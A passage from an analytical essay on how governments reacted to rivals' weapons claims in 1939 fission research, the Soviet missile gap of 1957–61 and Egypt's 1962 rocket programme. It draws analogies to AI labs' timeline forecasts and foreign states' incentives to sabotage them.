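Joliot also thought a bomb was many years away, if possible at all, as did Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. They were right about the only kind of bomb they had considered, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found that most nuclear physicists in 1939 expected the next generation to build any nuclear weapon, although the possibility of one was common knowledge. On 22 April *Nature* published a note by Hans von Halban, Joliot and Lew Kowarski with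 the French estimate of the number of neutrons. In May Adler and von Halban (1939), in *Nuclear Physics*, openly discussed the danger that a mass of uranium might explode.

### How Germany and Britain responded

Weart credits the April note with setting off officially supported research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. He writes that it led the physicist G. P. Thomson to warn the British government and begin his own uranium experiments.

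The German dates fit less well. Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen, and his assistant Wilhelm Hanle approached the education ministry on 22 April, the day the note came out in London. Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, traces this to a talk Hanle gave at a university colloquium. Unless they had seen the note early, they must have been reacting to earlier work, perhaps the French paper of March.

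Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the army on 24 April. They could have read the note over the weekend, but the passages that the website Weapons and Warfare quotes from their letter mention only the "newest developments in nuclear physics". They thought these would probably make possible an explosive far more powerful than any in use, and that the first country to use it would have an "unsurpassable advantage".

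*The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) states that after the French paper of March, the head of research at the German army's weapons office told his staff to collect everything published on fission and to prepare a new section for nuclear physics. There is therefore better evidence that the March paper prompted the army to act than that the more famous April paper did.

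Harteck said in 1967 that he had written the letter because pure science got no support in Germany and the War Office had money. Like a lab executive giving an interview, he understood the technology and stood to gain if the government took it seriously. The army took until 22 August to send him a positive answer.

The civilian side moved faster. Abraham Esau, who was in charge of physics at the Reich Research Council, called a meeting of experts in April, obtained some uranium and arranged a ban on exporting it. The ban was meant to secure Germany's own supply, but it also revealed Germany's interest to its rivals. Albert Einstein mentioned the halt to German uranium sales in the letter of 2 August 1939, drafted with Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb.

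German officials also heard from their own scientists. In a June article, the physicist Siegfried Flügge predicted that a chain reaction in uranium could cause an explosion like a volcanic eruption. Popp and de Klerk note that natural uranium cannot explode in this way, but they agree with earlier historians that the article was influential. The army founded its nuclear section within a week of the article, and according to Kant, it decided in August to take uranium more seriously. Flügge's exaggerated forecast may have done as much to start the German programme as the French measurements did.

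Werner Heisenberg, the programme's best-known physicist, later said that the government's interest also came from news that the American military was paying for atomic research. Lit Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* notes that the United States had allocated no money for a bomb before the war began, and suggests that alarming American headlines could have worried readers in Germany. If Heisenberg remembered correctly, the German government was partly responding to a rival programme that did not yet exist.

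The German response was also small. Popp and de Klerk put it at fewer than 100 people and about two million dollars over the whole war, roughly a thousandth of what the United States spent on its bomb. They argue that the scientists deliberately avoided progress that might interest politicians in a bomb. The main earlier explanations were mismanagement, scientific mistakes and wartime shortages. On either view, the publications of 1939 helped put uranium on the German government's agenda, but the government spent little on it.

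### The American publication halt

German, French and British scientists stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939. The United States was neutral, and its journals continued to publish fission research. In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper on how to build a reactor and asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing it. He also used the paper as leverage. Einstein told the government that it would eventually be published if officials had no interest in the work, and the government's uranium committee met again.

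That spring Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, so their result meant ordinary graphite would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish it, but agreed after a senior colleague at Columbia made the same request. German physicists later measured the absorption wrongly, abandoned carbon and relied on heavy water, a rare form of water, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

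On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made a new element, neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step towards making plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb. McMillan and Abelson had not seen the connection with fission, but others had, and protests against the publication came from as far away as Britain. In a secret report that July, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Berlin discussed using the same element to get energy. Whether he had read the Berkeley letter or worked out the step himself, it was too late to hide it from Germany.

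Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, had begun writing to journal editors in June, as German troops pursued the defeated French army. He asked them to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, who would decide which ones to hold back, and he promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at Berkeley submitted papers on the discovery of plutonium in January and March 1941, but the *Physical Review* did not print them until April 1946 (*How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published*, APS News, 2024).

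### Flerov reads the gap

Soviet scientists had begun by following the open literature. In May 1940 the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky received a *New York Times* article on atomic energy from his son at Yale. According to *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), The American Spectator's review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet project, the article alerted Soviet physicists to the possibility of a German bomb. The Carnegie Corporation's summary of Holloway's book (1995) adds that the physicists had not known until then how far American and German work had advanced. In July 1940 the Academy of Sciences set up a uranium commission at the urging of Vernadsky and the chemist Vitaly Khlopin.

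The Soviet government was harder to interest. In October 1940 two physicists in Kharkov, Maslov and Shpinel, filed a secret application for an atomic bomb, and Khlopin rejected the idea. Maslov tried again in February with *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941), which relied on recent research that foreign scientists had mostly published openly. The government started a bomb project a year and a half later.

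By then foreign scientists were publishing almost nothing on fission. Georgy Flerov, a 28-year-old physicist who had entered air force training because of the war, noticed the gap and concluded that the West was secretly working on a bomb. In the spring and summer of 1942 he wrote to Stalin, to Stalin's secretary and to Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of applying science to the war. *АТОМНАЯ ЭРА* ("The Atomic Era"), a history based on the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences, shows that Khlopin had noticed the gap too. In May 1942 he told Soviet military intelligence that the lack of publications was his only reason to think anyone was doing important secret work. He still thought a bomb was very unlikely to be built during the war.

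Flerov may also have had a clue from his own research. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by neutrons, and no American responded. The bookseller Ptak quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as later recalling that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

Intelligence reports as well as Flerov's letter helped start the Soviet bomb project, though the popular story mentions only the letter. In September 1941 an agent in London had confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* attributes the Kremlin's growing interest to reports like this one. A Wilson Center note on a letter by Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, credits both the scientists and the intelligence. Kaftanov recalled that Flerov's letter and material from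 military intelligence together led him to approach the physicist Abram Ioffe. The two men wrote to the State Defence Committee, and on 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order to resume uranium research and report on whether a bomb was possible. Flerov's inference helped, but Moscow already had more direct evidence for the same conclusion.

Bayes' rule shows both why the inference was reasonable and how it could have gone wrong. Suppose Flerov had started with a 10 percent belief in a secret bomb project. Such a project would empty the journals with probability 0.5, and they would empty for some other reason with probability 0.05. The silence then raises his belief to 53 percent. But the war gave physicists other work and editors other reasons for caution. If those made silence 30 percent likely even without a bomb project, his belief rises only to 16 percent. (All these figures are invented.)

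In the earlier illustration, an official who heard no timeline claim from a lab became less worried, because labs close to a decisive advantage usually make such claims. But Flerov became more worried, because people who had been publishing had stopped. A lab that went quiet after years of publishing forecasts and results could worry Beijing for the same reason.

The American silence was also poor evidence of what the government was doing. Breit's committee imposed it in the summer of 1940, when the government's uranium committee had done very little. Flerov's conclusion was correct by 1942, but a Soviet reader who drew it in the autumn of 1940 would have mistaken the caution of a few physicists for a state project.

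### Why nobody attacked

These governments started their own research, restricted exports and spied. None of them attacked a foreign laboratory because of what its scientists had published or stopped publishing. In 1939 there was little to attack apart from a few university experiments, and destroying one would not have stopped other physicists from repeating it.

In February 1943, Norwegian commandos sent from Britain blew up the heavy water production equipment at Vemork, Norway, and American bombers struck the plant that November. Both attacks relied on wartime intelligence about Germany's supplies. The Allies were already fighting Germany, so they did not have to weigh the risk of starting a war, which for most states is the largest drawback of open attack. Secrecy had also helped to make the plant a target, because Germany might have needed much less heavy water if Fermi had published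 his result on carbon.

Private scientists prompted these responses, and foreign governments had to guess how closely those scientists were working with their own states. Beijing has the same difficulty with American AI labs, which are private companies that advise and sell to the US government.

But unlike an AI lab's forecast, the French papers reported a measurement that any well-equipped laboratory could repeat and build on, so the obvious response was to start a programme. The papers gave Berlin no reason to think that France was close to a bomb. An AI company's timeline claim is weaker evidence because it contains nothing that a Chinese engineer could test or use. If Beijing believes the claim, though, it has reason to think that an American company is ahead and may soon succeed, and so has more reason to consider sabotage than Germany had in 1939.

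## Soviet missile claims, 1957 to 1961: exaggeration and an American build-up

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. TASS's *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957) added that such rockets could reach "any region of the globe". Less than six weeks later, a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then claimed publicly for more than two years that his factories were producing these missiles in quantity, but in mid-1961 the Soviet Union had only four launchers for them.

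Many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The US government responded by building missiles rather than attacking, and it kept building them after satellite photographs showed that the gap did not exist.

### A real rocket and an imaginary stockpile

*Soviet Propaganda Treatment of the USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability* (1959), a study by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, the American agency that monitored foreign media, lists everything Khrushchev had said publicly about ICBM production. In November 1957 he said that the Soviet Union had been the first to produce an ICBM. A year later he said that production had been "successfully set up". In January 1959 he said that "serial production" had been organised, and in February that it had been mastered.

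The wording also grew stronger in translation. Khrushchev had claimed "serial" production, which a Soviet engineer visiting the United States explained was a stage between prototypes and mass production. The official Soviet translators soon changed "serial" to "volume", and an American intelligence estimate later that year quoted Khrushchev as saying "mass production". His original claim may have been true in a narrow sense, because the Soviet Union had to build a series of rockets just for its tests.

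Sputnik made the Soviet claims more believable than claims made without evidence usually are. The launch was proof of the rocket's power that nobody could have faked, but it didn't show how many rockets the Soviets had or how quickly a crew could fire one. Khrushchev encouraged people to overlook the difference. He told an American reporter in 1957 that launching a satellite only required replacing the hydrogen warhead with instruments. In February 1959 he remarked with satisfaction that Western leaders had at first doubted his production claims but then decided that if the Russians said so, it must be true.

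Khrushchev had a reason to exaggerate. Soviet leaders knew that American bombers could reach them from bases around their borders, and that they had little to strike back at the United States with. *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* (Mihalka, 1982) argues that they consistently feigned strength when they were weak. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) also treats the missile claims as an attempt to deceive the West for political gain.

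Khrushchev came close to explaining the defensive part of this policy himself. *Khrushchev on Nuclear Strategy* (Gallagher and Southard, 1960), a CIA study of his statements, quotes a February 1959 speech in which he warned that a state may be tempted to start a war while conditions favor it if it thinks its adversary cannot hit its territory. Gallagher and Southard also found that he had never claimed a decisive advantage. Even in January 1960, when he said that the Soviet Union was "several years ahead" in mass-producing ICBMs, he admitted that a war would bring the country "great calamities" and that the West might eventually catch up.

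### Estimates without photographs

American agencies pooled their judgements in National Intelligence Estimates, which forecast how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. In December 1957, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) judged that the Soviet programme had an extremely high priority and might be on a "crash" basis. It defined a first capability as 10 missiles ready to fire and a substantial one as 500. A briefing from the same week, CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), changed the expected date of the first 10 from 1960 or 1961 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

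The figure of 500 came from an earlier scare about bombers, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection on the missile gap. At an air show in 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new Soviet long-range bombers, and Air Force intelligence assumed that at least as many more existed. Mihalka cites later estimates that only about ten were operational. By 1956 the official forecast was 500 bombers within four or five years. CIA economists then noticed that the bombers' tail numbers ran in groups of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, which implied half the output. When the bomber forecast collapsed, Kaplan writes, Air Force intelligence changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the 500.

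The table compares Khrushchev's claims with the forecasts American agencies made each year and the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had. The earliest forecasts are of missile numbers, and the later ones are of launcher numbers.

| Year | What Khrushchev claimed | What American agencies projected | Soviet ICBM launchers at mid-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | The Soviet Union was first to produce an ICBM | 500 by the end of 1962, or a year sooner in a crash programme | None |
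| 1958 | Production was "successfully set up" | Much the same, with perhaps 100 by 1959 or 1960 | None |
| 1959 | Serial production was organised, then mastered | 35 by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961 | None |
| 1960 | The Soviet Union was "several years ahead" in mass production | For mid-1961: Army and Navy 50, CIA 150, Air Force 200 | 4 |
| 1961 | In October he announced a test of a 50-megaton bomb | In June, 50 to 100 already in place; in September, 10 to 25 | 4 |

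Some early evidence suggested that the Soviet claims were exaggerated. American radar and listening posts could track Soviet test flights, which were few. A panel of missile experts that advised the CIA had expected 20 to 30 tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, but still thought that the Soviet Union could have 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962.

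CIA analysts also asked American contractors about building missile sites in the United States, and used the answers to estimate what a Soviet force of 500 missiles would require. They estimated up to half a million construction workers, but nobody had seen any sign of them. The analysts could explain this away because the U-2 spy planes, which had photographed the Soviet Union since 1956, had missed large parts of it. President Eisenhower had stopped the flights for 16 months during the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. The flights ended for good on 1 May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites.

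### What the satellites found

The first successful flight of an American photographic satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp but covered far more ground. Coverage mattered most because the CIA was trying to establish that there were few missile sites, which required looking nearly everywhere a site could be.

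By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good satellite coverage of more than half the area where ICBM sites were most likely. They also knew what to look for, since the sites in the field resembled the launch pads at the Soviet test range. This made their findings strong evidence against the Air Force's forecast of 200 launchers by mid-1961. At eight launchers per complex, the size analysts assumed for those under construction, 200 launchers would have meant 25 complexes, roughly a dozen of them in the covered area. The agencies had found five confirmed or possible complexes, and some were unfinished.

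Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the West, also reported in spring 1961 that the ICBM programme was practically non-existent and that Khrushchev was bluffing. His word alone did not persuade the agencies, whose June estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers, though a memorandum published by the State Department soon called that "probably too high".

The estimate of 21 September, printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the figure to between 10 and 25. According to the estimate, Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and wait for a smaller model. The rocket that had launched Sputnik was impressive in space because of its size, but its size also made it a poor weapon. It needed enormous support facilities, and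 its supercooled fuel could not stay in its tanks for long.

The same photographs that lowered the estimate of Soviet ICBMs also confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. Air Force intelligence rejected the new ICBM figure and put the number at about 50.

### Gilpatric's speech

Senior officials had known for months that the United States was ahead in missiles. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told the broadcaster WGBH that he and his superior, Robert McNamara, had concluded this by February or March 1961. McNamara said so informally to reporters and embarrassed the White House, because John Kennedy had just won an election in which his party had attacked the Republicans over an alleged Soviet lead.

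On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric gave a business audience in Virginia a speech that Kennedy had read beforehand. According to the extracts in TIME's *Our Real Strength*, Gilpatric said that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman Anyone Who Attacks U.S. Will Be Destroyed* also quotes his remark that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take Kremlin boasts at face value. He was hinting at the secret satellites.

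The Soviet Union was threatening Western access to Berlin at the time, and Gilpatric later recalled that the speech was meant partly to show Moscow that the United States would not back down there. The speech also upset Soviet leaders, and the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, accused the United States of preparing a surprise nuclear attack. A year later Khrushchev was placing medium-range missiles in Cuba. A CIA study lists both this deployment and the deceptive claims among his substitutes for a crash ICBM programme. Losing the use of those claims may have made him more willing to take the greater risk of putting missiles in Cuba, although he had other reasons for doing so, including the defence of its government.

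### Why the Americans kept building

Sputnik probably did more than Khrushchev's statements to start the American build-up. Bird and Bird write that the test and the satellite led Washington to begin or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Khrushchev's statements also had little influence on the forecast of 500 missiles, since the number came from the bomber scare.

His claims had more influence in 1959, when other evidence should have been lowering the estimates. CIA papers of January and June that year treated the start of mass production as fact. An analyst who believed this had to assume that the missiles were going to places that had not been photographed. The claim therefore helped a mistaken forecast last for perhaps two years, but only because nobody could check it.

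Rivalry between the armed services explains much of the rest of the American overestimate. All of them heard the same speeches and saw the same test data, but in 1960 the Air Force forecast four times as many Soviet launchers as the Army and Navy did. The Air Force wanted a large missile force of its own, and the other two competed with it for money. Industry had an interest too. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, was among those who pressed the CIA to raise its count of Soviet tests. He took his figures to Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, who confronted the head of the CIA with them in August 1958. Khrushchev gave these advocates statements to quote, but they would have made much the same case without him.

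The programmes that the missile gap had helped to justify continued after the gap was disproved. In the speech that dismissed Soviet boasts, Gilpatric announced that the government was speeding up deliveries of Polaris missile submarines and enlarging production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986) records how the size of the Minuteman force was settled. The Air Force first asked for several thousand missiles, then for 2,000, and after months of argument Gilpatric and McNamara recommended 1,000. This bargaining did not depend on how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961. Gilpatric thought that the Air Force was driven partly by fear of the Navy's lead with Polaris.

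The United States also had a respectable reason to continue its build-up. In the September estimate, American analysts still expected Soviet leaders to want several hundred ICBMs, and the Soviet force did grow to 38 launchers by mid-1962 and 91 by mid-1963. McNamara said in a 1967 speech that the United States had guarded against a possible Soviet build-up, and would not have needed such a large arsenal had it known more about Soviet plans. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the missile gap set patterns in the arms race that lasted throughout the Cold War. If so, Khrushchev's exaggeration did him serious harm, because it helped the United States justify a force far larger than his own. Mihalka notes that German officials in the 1930s had seen this danger, and began to understate the pace of their build-up when inflated figures for their forces pushed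 Britain to rearm.

### Preventive war considered and rejected

American officials had discussed preventive war openly before Khrushchev made these claims. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet atomic test, the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. President Truman's administration disowned the idea, and the Air Force suspended a general who had talked of destroying Soviet atomic sites. NSC 68, a secret policy paper from April 1950, had already rejected a surprise attack, arguing that many Americans would find it repugnant and that atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender or stop its army from taking most of Europe and Asia.

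In September 1953, Eisenhower wrote privately to his secretary of state that if the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely became unbearable, the government might have to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. This is close to the reasoning that Powell later modelled. But by August 1954 Eisenhower was telling reporters that preventive war had become impossible because it would leave cities in ruins, and his official security policy ruled it out a few months later.

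The missile gap seemed to show a rival about to pull ahead, which could have revived the idea of preventive war. Gallagher and Southard thought that Khrushchev might strike first if he saw signs of American "desperation over a deteriorating U.S. position", though they judged the risk small at the time. Khrushchev seems to have agreed that it was small. He told one American visitor in 1958 that "under your system the United States can't start a war", and a CIA (1958) survey of Soviet propaganda found that Moscow had stopped short of accusing the American government of planning a preventive war.

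The United States also had a good alternative to attacking, since it could afford to build missiles faster than the Soviet Union. An attack would have brought terrible losses even against the actual Soviet force, because Soviet bombers could have reached some American cities and Soviet medium-range missiles could have destroyed much of Western Europe.

Khrushchev's claims further reduced the temptation to attack because he said that he already had the missiles. An American who believed him would have expected any attack to bring them down on American cities. But in June 1959 he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that 30 billion roubles spent over five or six years would buy enough missiles to destroy every industrial centre in the United States and Europe, then insisted that he was only describing what was possible. Lab executives who forecast superintelligence in two years are also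 describing a power they do not yet have, so a government that believes them can conclude that it still has two years to stop them.

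## Egypt's rockets, 1962: an announcement followed by covert attacks

On 21 July 1962 Egypt fired four rockets in front of foreign reporters at a desert site 50 miles from Cairo. According to *Scrapbook 2* (1962), a transcription of press reports from that month, President Gamal Abdel Nasser told the reporters that the rockets were "in large-scale production". Asked about their range, he answered "a little south of Beirut", which meant Israel. Two days later Egypt paraded about 20 more rockets through Cairo. According to JTA's *Nasser Says He Is Preparing for War on Israel; Will Use Rockets*, Nasser also told the crowds that some of his new weapons would remain secret.

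Like Khrushchev, Nasser claimed much more than his factories could deliver. Within two months of the announcement, Israeli agents had abducted a man who bought parts for the rockets, and that winter they sent bombs to the engineers' offices.

### The German engineers

After the 1956 war Nasser doubted that his bombers could get through to Israel, and the Soviet Union refused to sell him missiles. NTI's *Egypt Missile Overview*, a history by an American arms-control organisation, describes how he turned to rocket engineers at a research institute in Stuttgart. In 1960 Eugen Sänger, Wolfgang Pilz and Paul Goercke brought designs to Cairo, some based on the German V-2 from the Second World War. Heinz Krug, the institute's former manager, ran a company in Munich that bought the parts.

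The work attracted the engineers because their institute was badly organised and West Germany had agreed not to build rockets with a range above 32 kilometres. *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und „Todesstrahlen“* (Riegler, 2014), a study based on Austrian, German and Swiss archives, gives Pilz's own figure of at most 20 Germans in the rocket group. Hundreds of other Germans and Austrians were building jet aircraft for Egypt, and newspapers often treated the two groups as one.

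### What Israel knew before the launch

The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman writes in *Killing the Killers* that the launch panicked Israeli officials and that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, "had never guessed" what Nasser was developing. Other evidence suggests that it had. According to Riegler, a Mossad team began watching Pilz in 1959. An Austrian diplomat reported in 1962 that Israeli intelligence had long known that Egypt was looking for German rocket experts, but that Egypt seemed to have kept the work itself secret.

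In 1961 the head of the Mossad, Isser Harel, gave the prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, intelligence that Egypt was planning to launch a rocket. Ben-Gurion ordered Israel's weapons developers to do so first, and they launched Shavit 2 that July, during an election campaign (ISRAEL21c, *Did you know Israel sent a rocket into space in 1961?*). So when Egypt displayed its rockets in 1962, Israeli leaders were probably surprised by how far the project had come rather than by its existence.

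### The campaign against the engineers

After the display, Harel put the Mossad on an emergency footing. Its agents broke into Egyptian embassies in Europe and secretly copied Egyptian mail in Zurich. On 16 August Harel showed Ben-Gurion an order from Pilz for the materials to make 900 missiles. Riegler dates the order to 24 March, four months before the display. A Mossad report on the reaction described "an atmosphere of near panic", a phrase the Jerusalem Post used as the title of its extract from Bergman's book *Rise and Kill First*.

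The Mossad had also learned that the missiles' guidance systems barely worked. Egypt could not mass-produce the missiles until the Germans had solved this problem. Harel reasoned that removing the Germans before they solved it would end the project, so he proposed to kidnap or kill them.

On 11 September agents abducted Krug in Munich. Bergman writes that they took him to Israel, questioned him for months and then killed him on Harel's orders. In late November, bombs sent by post badly injured Pilz's secretary and killed five Egyptian workers at the rocket factory. In February 1963 a gunman in West Germany shot at Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics specialist working for Egypt, but did not injure him. Riegler warns that many books on the campaign lack references and that some of their authors are close to Israel's security services. But he cites no account in which the campaign killed a senior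 rocket designer.

On 2 March 1963, at a hotel in Basel, an Israeli named Joseph Ben-Gal and an Austrian named Otto Joklik told Goercke's daughter that nobody could guarantee her father's safety unless he left Egypt. Swiss police arrested them that day. A Swiss court gave them only two months in prison, partly because it accepted that Ben-Gal sincerely believed his country was in mortal danger.

Joklik had helped create that belief. He had worked briefly for Egypt, and in October 1962 he offered his knowledge to the Israeli embassy in Vienna. He described one secret Egyptian project to fill warheads with radioactive cobalt and another to build two atomic bombs. Israeli experts doubted that either was feasible, but Harel was already convinced of the danger.

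The arrests brought the campaign into the open and set Harel against Ben-Gurion. West Germany was secretly sending Israel weapons and had promised it $500 million in credit, so Ben-Gurion had much to lose from a scandal in Germany. Harel had persuaded three Israeli journalists to investigate the engineers. Howard, in *Nasser's 'Nazi Rockets'*, describes the panic that spring over newspaper and radio reports of atom bombs, "fatal microbes" and "death rays". In a memorandum of 22 March, included in the Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program* (1963), an American official judged that the Israeli publicity reflected genuine concern, but also that Israel was trying to justify its agents' operations in Europe.

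Shimon Peres, the deputy defence minister, then had the armed forces and his ministry reassess the threat. They found no evidence that Egypt was working on weapons of mass destruction and dismissed Joklik as a charlatan. Harel resigned on 25 March. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles*, Ben-Gurion halted the campaign, and Harel's successor, Meir Amit, said Harel had overestimated the danger. The Mossad kept spying on the engineers. That August it recruited Otto Skorzeny, a former SS commando leader, who obtained reports that the guidance system was failing.

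In the earlier illustration, covert sabotage was worthwhile even at a fairly low level of belief because it had few downsides for the attacker. The downsides of Harel's campaign grew much larger after the police caught two of its agents.

### How dangerous the rockets were

American intelligence agencies assessed the programme in the National Security Archive's *The Advanced Weapons Programs of the UAR and Israel* (1963). The UAR, or United Arab Republic, was Egypt's official name. The agencies concluded that Egypt had fired research rockets and was trying to turn them into weapons. The rockets in the parade looked like early attempts at this, and the agencies had no information that a military version had flown. They thought the larger missile might carry 500 pounds about 230 miles, whereas Time had reported a range of 360 miles after the launch. They considered the smaller one "virtually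 useless as a weapons system" and had no evidence of chemical, biological or radioactive warheads.

By December the agencies expected the larger missile to have a typical error of five to ten miles, and they called its military value "trifling" in an estimate printed in the Jewish Virtual Library's *John F. Kennedy Administration* (1963). If the errors follow a bell curve and half the missiles land within five miles of the target, fewer than 3 in 100 will land within one mile. If half land within ten miles, fewer than 1 in 100 will. The 900 missiles could together have carried about 200 tonnes at most. They would have been nearly useless against an airfield, though they could have terrified a city.

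General Yitzhak Rabin, later Israel's prime minister, accepted much of this in talks in Washington in November 1963. In the Jewish Virtual Library's record of the talks, written by President Kennedy's aide Robert Komer, Rabin agreed that the missiles could only frighten civilians and perhaps disrupt the call-up of Israel's reserves. But he feared that a large missile force would make Nasser overconfident enough to attack, and he already had to order equipment to meet a threat expected in 1966 or 1967.

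Komer replied that the Israelis were describing what Egypt could conceivably build, as American agencies had done with the Soviet Union when they predicted a missile gap. He doubted that a country so short of foreign currency would spend over $500 million on 1,000 primitive missiles. He also told Rabin that Israeli intelligence seemed to be "overselling" its own government on the danger.

Several people exaggerated the threat. Nasser claimed large-scale production that did not exist, Joklik described weapons that Egypt could not make, and Harel encouraged the alarm in the press. But the order for 900 missiles was real, and NTI confirms that Egypt planned to build that many by 1970. The Mossad was right about Egypt's ambitions, but Harel was wrong to treat them as likely to be achieved soon.

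### The display, the secret order and the state of war

The Israeli attacks may have begun before Nasser said anything to the reporters. Riegler writes that the Mossad started with threatening letters, and he lists a plane crash on 7 July 1962, two weeks before the launch, among its harsher measures. The crash killed the wife of Hassan Kamil, the arms dealer who had recruited many of the engineers. Its cause remains unexplained.

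The display led to the Mossad's emergency and to the search that uncovered Pilz's order, but in Bergman's account the immediate reason for Harel's plan was the order itself, which Nasser never meant Israel to see. Nasser's boast and the order also seemed to confirm each other. An Israeli who had heard him claim large-scale production would naturally read a list of parts for 900 missiles as proof of it, although Egypt had only asked for the parts.

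Egypt's rockets and their announcement would not have mattered much to Israel if the two countries had been at peace. They had fought in 1948 and 1956 and were still formally at war. Egypt's smaller rocket was a near copy of the French Véronique, and the same German had designed both. Israel did not threaten French engineers over the Véronique, and it ordered 250 missiles from a French company in 1963. Israel was also more afraid because the engineers in Egypt were German. Golda Meir, Israel's foreign minister, told parliament that Germans were once again taking part in an effort to destroy Jews, 18 years after Hitler's fall.

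A state can also provoke preventive action without announcing anything. Israel said little about its nuclear reactor at Dimona, but the American agencies thought an Israeli bomb would matter far more than Egypt's missiles, and they mentioned a possible Egyptian air strike on Dimona.

### What ended the programme

The attacks did not stop the work. In July 1963, four months after Harel resigned, Egypt paraded one of its missiles on a mobile launcher and showed a new two-stage rocket. The attacks may even have kept some engineers in Egypt, because Krug's abductors and Kleinwächter's attacker both struck in West Germany. Pilz publicly demanded safety guarantees before he would go home, and the West German government said it could not give them (JTA's *Bonn Refuses to Guarantee Safety of German Scientists Leaving Egypt*).

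Many engineers left after the attacks ended. Riegler describes a wave of about 100 departures that began in spring 1964. Egypt had stopped paying some salaries and had fallen out with Kamil over money. West Germany was expanding a rocket test site and had joined a European project to build a satellite launcher, and both offered well-paid work. The government in Bonn had decided against a law to bring the engineers back, partly because it feared Arab states would retaliate by recognising East Germany. On 26 March 1963, the day after Harel resigned, a senior official suggested finding the engineers other jobs instead.

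The Israeli campaign may have helped indirectly by making the engineers an embarrassment to Bonn. Some may also have accepted the offers out of fear, as Bergman suggests. Pilz's contract ran until the summer of 1964, so a frightened engineer might have stayed until his contract ended. NTI credits Israel's covert and diplomatic pressure with ending German participation by mid-1965.

Egypt could replace some of the people it lost. JTA's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* reports that more than 120 new German technicians and engineers arrived in the winter of 1964–65. The senior designers were harder to replace, and Pilz, the last of them, left in 1965.

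Even with the Germans' help, Egypt had not produced a working guidance system in five years. It had no precision industry to make the parts, and it was running out of foreign currency to buy them. Riegler concludes that these weaknesses did more than Israeli sabotage to end the programme, and the evidence supports him. NTI also says Egypt never put any of the missiles into service because of the guidance problem. The rockets played no significant part in the war of June 1967, and Egypt cancelled the funding that year.

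Some Israeli officials eventually saw an advantage in leaving a bad programme alone. In March 1965 they told Austrian diplomats that Abba Eban, soon to be foreign minister, thought it would be clumsy to remove the Austrian aircraft engineers and so stop Nasser from wasting his money. Eban thought Israel was better off if Nasser built bad aircraft than if he bought good ones abroad. Egypt later turned to a foreign supplier for missiles, obtaining Soviet Scuds in 1973. Half of these could be expected to land within about 400 metres of their targets.

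### Differences from an AI project

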